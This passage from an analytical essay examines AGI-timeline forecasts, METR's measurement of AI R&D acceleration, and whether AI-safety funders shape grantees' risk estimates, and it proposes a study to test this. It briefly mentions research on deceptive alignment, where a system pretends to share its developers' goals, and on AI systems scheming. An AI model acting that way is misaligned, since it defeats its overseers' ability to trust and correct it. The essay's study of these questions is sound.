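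Her published 45% and his 2026 figure differ by between 1.3 and 2.1 in log-odds. The upper value counts as "far", even though the two people have never disagreed.

The date of a statement matters because of what people learned between it and later statements. Time alone would instead have lowered the panelist's estimate. If she had spread her 45% evenly over the years to 2043, three years without AGI should have reduced it to about 40%.

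### Who moved towards whom

Between 2020 and 2022 Cotra, the funder's employee, moved her date for advanced AI ten years earlier, which brought it close to the date Bensinger gave for MIRI, the grantee. She was responding to evidence about AI, and the change doesn't show that MIRI persuaded her.

By September 2025, when Rodriguez interviewed him, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to 2029. He had a new forecasting model, and METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down even though they believed they were working faster. He took this to mean that enthusiastic reports from AI companies were unreliable. In April 2026 he moved his median earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's newer results showed faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

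Lifland's median for the Automated Coder stayed about two years later than Kokotajlo's in all three forecasts up to August. In November, Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher about three years earlier, which closed most of the gap with Kokotajlo, and both now expect it in 2027.

They also deferred to other researchers. Kokotajlo would have chosen a doubling time shorter than five months if he hadn't given weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. In November, one of the group's checks was a simple model by Tom Davidson, who used to work at Open Philanthropy. Because these forecasters learn from each other and from the same few measurements, similar dates from several of them are weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

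It is impossible to tell whether Coefficient's staff have changed their estimates as much. If they have read the same evidence, many of them probably expect AGI earlier than the panel did in 2023, but that is a guess.

### Measured progress

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so its authors can check it against real events. In April 2026 they estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. They also noted that China hasn't merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and that the leading companies are probably less secure than the one in the story. The scenario's largest error was about how much public attention AI would get.

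The overall score depends heavily on which measures it includes. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction were raising the average. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction, and revenue is hard to explain unless customers find the systems useful.

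METR published the most influential measurement on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

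Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. They estimate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

The same arithmetic gives a much smaller speed-up at the bottom of METR's range. If progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.3, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.24. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. The case for 2027 therefore depends a lot on the true figure being near the middle of METR's range or above it.

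There are reasons to doubt METR's estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR also thought the figure could understate the future pace if further automation speeds up research again. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

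Evidence from ordinary work gives less support to early dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clean tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. His data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, so they don't directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic.

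Wiblin made a similar point in July with the example of a café in Stockholm run by an AI manager. The manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Nobody knows whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, and Wiblin considers this one of the main open questions about timelines. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

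Progress in 2026 is evidence against the late dates that funders' staff published between 2020 and 2022. Paul Christiano wrote in March that AI had advanced about as fast as the 90th percentile of his 2021 expectations, and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with the trends. The case for 2027 in particular is weaker. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Cotra, now at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her but reports that most people in the field still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

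### Early dates and high risk

Someone can expect AGI very soon and still think a catastrophe is unlikely, for example because they think AI systems will be easy to control. In the Summit survey, respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

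MIRI and Open Philanthropy disagreed mostly about what happens once advanced AI exists. In 2022, Cotra's date for advanced AI and the MIRI researcher's were about four years apart. In 2021, every MIRI respondent to Bensinger's survey gave a higher risk estimate than every respondent from Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters and Joe Carlsmith also disagreed less about when advanced AI will arrive than about what happens after it does.

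Dates can still change a risk estimate that has a deadline. Someone who doubles their probability of AGI by 2050 may also double their estimate of a catastrophe by then, without thinking AGI is any more dangerous. The panel's catastrophe question assumed AGI by 2070, which removes most of this effect. Some remains, because someone who expects AGI in 2027 may also think there is too little time left to make it safe.

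## What a gap does and does not show about incentives

Most grantees with usable estimates give figures close to their funders', while MIRI's leaders give figures far above those of both their funders. Neither result settles whether money affects what people say, because each could have several causes. To separate these causes, it would help to know what grantees said before their first grant, whether their estimates changed after the funder changed its mind, whether they answer differently when anonymous, and what experts without such funding think.

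### Explanations of a small gap

If grantees agree with a funder because it selected people who already shared its views, their estimates should be the same now as before their first grant, and the applicants it rejected should hold views further from its own. Existing grantees would have no reason to change their estimates when the funder's staff revise theirs, although grantees chosen the next year may hold different views.

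Selection can also happen before the funder sees an application, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared surveys of AI safety researchers to surveys of philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God although most philosophers don't.

If grantees agree with their funder because of its influence, their estimates should move towards the funder's after the first grant and again whenever the funder revises its figure. A grantee who has changed only what she says in public will answer differently in an anonymous survey. Matching answers don't rule out influence, though, because she may have come to believe the funder's figure.

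Funders and grantees may also agree because they read the same papers and watch the same AI systems. If so, estimates from funded and rejected applicants should rise and fall together, and grantees' estimates should not lag behind the funder's published figures. Experts who have read the same work but received no grant should also give similar estimates.

Finally, staff move between the two sides, as Ajeya Cotra did when she left Coefficient for METR. If these moves explain the agreement, the agreement should be strongest at organisations that hired the funder's former employees, and people's estimates should not change when they move. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR has also hired people from Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR would be the most suitable organisation for this test, but its staff have published no comparable risk estimates.

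### Explanations of a large gap

A grantee who sincerely disagrees with the funder should give the same estimate before and after the grant, in public and in private. She should also be able to name the step in the argument where they disagree. Some people with no money at stake should share her view for the same reasons.

If a grantee is using alarm to raise money, her public estimate of the risk should be higher than her anonymous one, and higher when donors are listening than when they are not. She would also be likely to claim that her own work would remove much of the danger.

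A large gap can also mean that the reader has compared the grantee with the wrong funder. If the grantee agrees with another donor who provides more of its budget, the gap should shrink when the reader uses that donor instead. Comparing MIRI with either of its two known funders still leaves a gap. The choice of funder matters more for groups with public money. By the count in *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023.

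| Explanation | Before and after a first grant | After the funder revises | Anonymous and attributed answers | Experts without the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | No change | Current grantees stay put, but the next intake differs | Same | Widely spread |
| Funder influence | Grantees move towards the funder | Grantees follow | Attributed answers are closer to the funder's, unless beliefs have changed too | Further from the funder |
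| Shared evidence | Funded and rejected applicants move together | Grantees have already moved | Same | Close, if they read the same work |
| Movement of staff | Individuals don't change, but an organisation's average moves when it hires | Former staff don't follow | Same | Further from the funder |
| Sincere disagreement | No change | No change without new arguments | Same | Some share the grantee's view |
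| Alarm to raise money | High while applying, perhaps lower afterwards | Depends on what now persuades the funder | Attributed answers are higher | Lower than the grantee |
| A different funder | Close to the other funder | Grantees may follow the other funder | Depends on whether that funder selects or influences | No clear prediction |

### How selection alone can produce agreement

Suppose a funder's staff all put the risk at 20%. A hundred researchers apply, with twenty at each of five estimates. The funder prefers applicants who share its view of the problem but doesn't automatically reject anyone.

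| Applicant's estimate | Applicants | Chance of a grant | Grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| 90% | 20 | 5% | 1 |

Without anyone changing their mind or distorting their answer, the share who agree with the funder's estimate rises from 20% of applicants to 57% of grantees (16 of 28). The share who are "far" from the funder (a gap above 2 in log-odds) falls from 40% to 7%. If the funder renews grants at the same rates, about 83% of the remaining grantees will share its estimate.

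The funder doesn't have to ask about risk. It might judge only whether each project looks useful, and people who put the risk at 20% might tend to propose the projects its staff find useful.

Influence could produce the same 28 estimates if the funder picked 28 applicants at random and most of them then moved towards 20%. A survey of grantees can't distinguish selection from influence, but a survey of rejected applicants can. Under selection, only 4 of the 72 rejected applicants, or about 6%, share the funder's estimate, compared with about 20% under random choice.

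### Public and anonymous estimates

The longest public argument about whether people adjust the estimates they give in public took place in 2021, in forum discussions of Joe Carlsmith's report and Rob Bensinger's survey. Bensinger thought that effective altruists, including Open Philanthropy's staff, had a record of giving low numbers in public. He cited Holden Karnofsky's 2016 forecast for transformative AI, which gave a lower limit but no upper limit. He also cited 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at 1% to 10%, although Bensinger believed that most specialists would give a higher figure.

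He suggested a social reason, which is that people sound like careful scientists when they call a strange new risk unlikely but worth attention, and like cranks when they call it likely. People might also fear that a high number would start a panic or encourage countries to race. Carlsmith replied that exaggerating out of caution was also a danger, and that he had tried to avoid erring in either direction.

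Bensinger's survey seemed at first to support him. Michael Aird compared its anonymised results with about fifteen earlier estimates in his database, and they ranked roughly fourth highest, although many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. Another participant in the discussion admitted they had twice given lower probabilities than usual when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting.

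Aird then pointed out that if anonymity raises estimates, other anonymous surveys should also have come out high, but three earlier ones had given lower averages than Bensinger's on fairly similar questions. He suspected that something particular to Bensinger's survey had attracted worried people or encouraged high answers.

One of the three was the August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Respondents estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, as well as its possible causes. The write-up, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, withheld the full results, but one of the organisers gave the overall estimates in the discussion. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, compared with a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% on Bensinger's misalignment question. The medians differ by 1.35 in log-odds, even though the 2020 question was broader and should have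 drawn higher answers.

MIRI's staff made up 19% of the people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the 2020 survey. That explains little of the difference in estimates, because the median among Bensinger's respondents from other named organisations was still 26%. Bensinger noticed that the 2020 survey offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers feel more normal.

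Two anonymous surveys of similar people can differ by more than the cut-off for "near". Comparing an anonymous survey with a list of public statements can't reveal a modest effect of anonymity, because differences in wording and in who replied could easily hide the effect or produce a similar gap.

MIRI's case is a little clearer because its staff gave very high estimates both under their own names and anonymously. In 2021, Nate Soares put the risk by 2070 above 77% under his own name. His colleagues' anonymised answers to Bensinger's misalignment question that year had a median of 70%. This counts against the idea that MIRI exaggerates its concern in public, though the colleagues were sending their answers to a co-worker.

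Estimates differ more among the funder's own staff. Carlsmith published 5% in 2021, while three of the four Open Philanthropy respondents to Bensinger's misalignment question answered 35% or more. Carlsmith's 2070 deadline and narrower question explain some of the difference. Still, a grantee who wanted to match her funder's estimate would have needed to know whether to match the published report or her grantmaker's private opinion.

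### Before and after the money

No one seems to have published a collection of grantees' estimates from before and after their first grants, so the most direct test of funders' influence relies on a few individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky held his views on AI before he met Tallinn, who gave money after finding no flaw in them, so in this case the grantee persuaded the funder. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a figure of 70% in 2023 as an employee of OpenAI and again in 2026 as head of a nonprofit, when his income came from a very different source, though he may not have meant exactly the same event.

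Carlsmith's revision of his estimate in May 2022 offers a rough test of whether grantees' estimates follow those of funders' staff. Buck Shlegeris's recorded estimate fell between 2020 and 2023, while Carlsmith's at least doubled. Katja Grace's rose between 2022 and 2023. Both grantees' later estimates were for a different event than their earlier ones, so it isn't clear that either person changed their mind. These comparisons are too few and too mismatched to show whether Carlsmith's revision influenced them.

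### Experts with other employers

Researchers whose pay doesn't depend on these funders might serve as a comparison group. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey sent to about 20,000 AI researchers. Half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. The median at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security was 25%, which is 1.8 higher than 5% in log-odds. The Summit question covered catastrophe from any cause, not just AI, but most of the difference is probably real.

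Exaggeration, selection into the field or better understanding could each explain the gap, as they could the one between experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament. If estimates differ only by chance, the people who join the field are those who happened to guess too high, and outsiders should discount their estimates. But if some people are better at spotting danger, they may join first and be right.

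Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey of AI researchers used for comparison because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others did the same, the survey overstates how worried AI researchers are.

These researchers also face financial pressure, since an expert with no grant may have an employer who prefers low risk estimates. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

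People at AI companies who know the safety field well are perhaps the most informative group. Dario Amodei (25%) and Victoria Krakovna (20%) give estimates much like those of Coefficient's grantees, and neither depends on Coefficient for a salary. This suggests that people in the same intellectual circle can reach similar numbers without being paid by the same organization.

### The Worldviews Contest

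Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest gave people a financial reason to disagree with the funder. The judges were anonymous, which discouraged entrants from writing to suit one judge's beliefs, a small example of the influence this section discusses. The protection was partial because entrants knew the panel's range of estimates and that its views broadly matched the organisation's published work. The rules also promised blind grading only for the initial screening.

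The rules also favoured essays that disagreed with the judges. Two-thirds of the judging weight went to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and the remaining third went to clarifying the concepts involved. An essay that repeated the judges' opinions could score well only on the second criterion.

Schukraft announced six winners from 135 submissions. Five of them, with $187,500 of the $225,000, argued for later AGI or attacked a reason for thinking it dangerous:

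- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that interest rates show investors don't expect transformative AI within thirty years.
- Quintin Pope won $50,000 for denying that human evolution supports a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow its safety training.
- David Wheaton won $37,500 for putting the default probability of deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1%.
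- Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably existentially safe.
- Alex Bates won $25,000 for a way of combining uncertain estimates that produces a lower risk than a simple average.

The essay by the sixth winner, Zach Freitas-Groff, is harder to place, since he found AI control much more likely than extinction.

Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters were far less worried about AI than the AI experts were. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the organisation's view of AI.

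The awards show that the funder would pay for and publicise arguments that its own estimates were too high, but not that those arguments changed the estimates. When a reader asked, Schukraft replied that the winning entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that it was unsurprising for the best challenges to be more sceptical than the staff. One entry that didn't win, by Marius Hobbhahn, argued in the other direction, for shorter timelines than Cotra's.

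Several people in the field thought the funder had been too generous to the sceptics. Zvi, who had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, was puzzled that the judges rated the essay so highly. Zach Stein-Perlman worried that readers would defer to weak essays because a high-status funder had chosen them. Another reader was upset that Open Philanthropy appeared to be growing less worried just as the problem became urgent. These complaints suggest that not everyone believed the funder paid only for alarm.

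A prize is still weaker evidence than a continuing grant. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) distinguishes "push funding", which pays for research in advance, from "pull funding", which pays afterwards for work that succeeded. A prizewinner has already written the essay and can't lose the money by disagreeing again. A grantee has staff to pay and must apply for renewal, so a funder that wants agreement can get it through renewals while still giving prizes to critics. The seven awards also totaled only $300,000, less than 0.1% of Coefficient's published AI safety grants for 2025.

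The Forecasting Research Institute's other funding is therefore better evidence of openness than the prize. Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute over three years, 84 times the prize, and the institute published the superforecasters' low estimates while those grants were running. But Open Philanthropy was paying the institute to measure opinion, which is easier to defend to colleagues than paying a group of sceptics for years to argue that AI is safe. Long-term grants to such a group would be better evidence of openness than any prize.

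### The case that funders reward alarm

The most systematic published argument is in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which studies how the field produces and spreads its beliefs. It describes four activities that reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Donors who believe in existential risk pay for much of this. A student can encounter the idea in a reading group, choose a career because of it, do research that assumes it, and then be surveyed as an expert. The FTX Future Fund's grants enlarged the community and its influence in under a year.

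Researchers can also exaggerate without intending to. Transformer quotes a warning from a paper on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals, that concerned researchers may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the work criticised in the paper. Aird noted in 2021 that he could be biased towards higher estimates because they made his own work on AI seem more important.

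Someone who puts the risk at one in a million will rarely apply for an AI safety grant. This explains why the field as a whole is worried, but it doesn't show that funders pay more for higher estimates. If they did, applicants who put the risk at 60% would receive more money than those who put it at 10%, and the known cases don't show that. Open Philanthropy funded both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ben Garfinkel gave Carlsmith's argument a probability of 0.4%.

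Respondents to the 2020 survey also estimated the risk in a world where effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists did no further work on AI safety or governance. The median rose from 10% to 25%. Taken at face value, the two medians mean that these communities' work removes 60% of the risk. A fundraiser might want donors to believe this, but respondents gave their estimates in an anonymised survey, and a person would have to believe roughly the same thing to choose the career for honest reasons.

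### The case that funders reward agreement

Transformer makes the better-documented accusation. A close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the field outside the AI companies, and funders and researchers often share offices, friends and partners. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The article warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". One person who reviews applicants explained that this happens without bad intent, because vetting a stranger takes work and choosing someone he already knows is much easier.

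Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (the study of AI systems' internal workings) partly to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, researchers have learned what funders like. But *A genealogy of AI safety* counts only about $1 million in grants for interpretability and finds that the field received about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Grants on that scale can't explain much of the enthusiasm, although companies also spend money on their own interpretability teams.

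David Thorstad raised a related objection when Open Philanthropy announced its contest. He argued that discussion within a like-minded, self-selected group tends to make its members more extreme, and that a panel of employees would mostly confirm what the organisation already believed. He wanted outside scientists among the judges. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink, and expected most entries to come from people with the staff's basic outlook. He also feared that the judges might miss an excellent point written in an unfamiliar style. But the purpose of the contest was to change the staff's minds, and he thought outsiders couldn't judge what would do that. Thorstad answered that the arguments the staff found convincing might not be the correct ones.

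The two sides disagree about what the contest was for, and both have a point. Employees are the best judges of what persuades employees, but if they share a blind spot, a contest they judge themselves is unlikely to reveal it.

Three points weigh against the broader accusation. First, Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so at least one grantee felt able to publish this criticism. Second, the article concedes that a small talent pool naturally produces a close social network, and that its sources thought people generally handled conflicts of interest in good faith. Third, the article's evidence is mostly about who knows whom and what they study. It gives no example of a grantee who changed a risk estimate to suit a funder, and MIRI got money from Open Philanthropy while their staffs disagreed about the danger.

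None of this rules out less visible pressure. Surveys of existing grantees would miss any organisations that never applied because they expected rejection, and any people who kept quiet about their estimates for fear of losing a grant.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would have an independent organiser ask everyone who applies to a funder for a few probabilities before the funder decides on their application, and promise never to show the funder individual answers. The organiser would specify the event, the deadline and the condition in each question, and ask separately for a best guess and for the risk under business as usual. The staff who choose the grants would answer the same questions. Everyone would answer again every six months for three years, whether or not they got a grant or changed jobs.

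The answers at the time of application measure selection. If successful applicants are already closer to the staff than unsuccessful ones, the funder is choosing people who agree with it, directly or through the projects it prefers. Later answers measure influence. With *D* for a person's distance from the staff's median in log-odds:

influence = (fall in average *D* among funded applicants) − (fall in average *D* among rejected applicants)

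Suppose funded and rejected applicants both start 1.6 away from the funder's staff estimates, and after a year the funded applicants are 1.0 away and the rejected ones 1.4. The rejected applicants moved 0.2 closer, which shared evidence could explain. The funded applicants moved 0.6 closer, and the extra 0.4 is the estimate of the funding's influence.

Funded and rejected applicants differ in ways besides funding, so the funder should draw lots among applications that its staff can't rank. About 63 people in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, if changes in *D* have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the study would need about 141 in each group. A single round might not have enough borderline applications, so the organiser would probably have to combine several rounds.

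Two further experiments could run among the same people:

- The organiser tells a random half of participants that their answers will appear under their names, and tells the rest that they won't. If named grantees give higher estimates than anonymous ones, they are performing alarm. If their estimates are closer to the funder's, they are performing agreement. If unfunded researchers shift in the same way, the cause is probably concern for their reputation in general.
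- The organiser keeps each new set of staff estimates secret for six months and then shows it to a random half of participants. People who moved before seeing it were responding to shared evidence. If grantees and unfunded researchers respond equally once they see it, they are probably treating the staff as well informed. If only grantees respond, money is the likelier reason.

Tracking people as they change jobs would show how much of an organisation's agreement with its funder came from hiring the funder's former staff. The study would still miss anyone who adjusted their views in the hope of a grant long before applying for one. To estimate that effect, the organiser would also need to survey students and researchers who haven't yet decided whether to enter the field.

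New donors may also soon provide a natural experiment. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* expects unprecedented sums from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from OpenAI's foundation. Some organisations that now depend on Coefficient or Tallinn will get a different main funder. To use this as a test, someone would have to record organisations' estimates before the money arrives. If the estimates of those that change funder then move towards the new funder's, while those of similar organisations do not change, that would be much better evidence of influence than any gap published so far.
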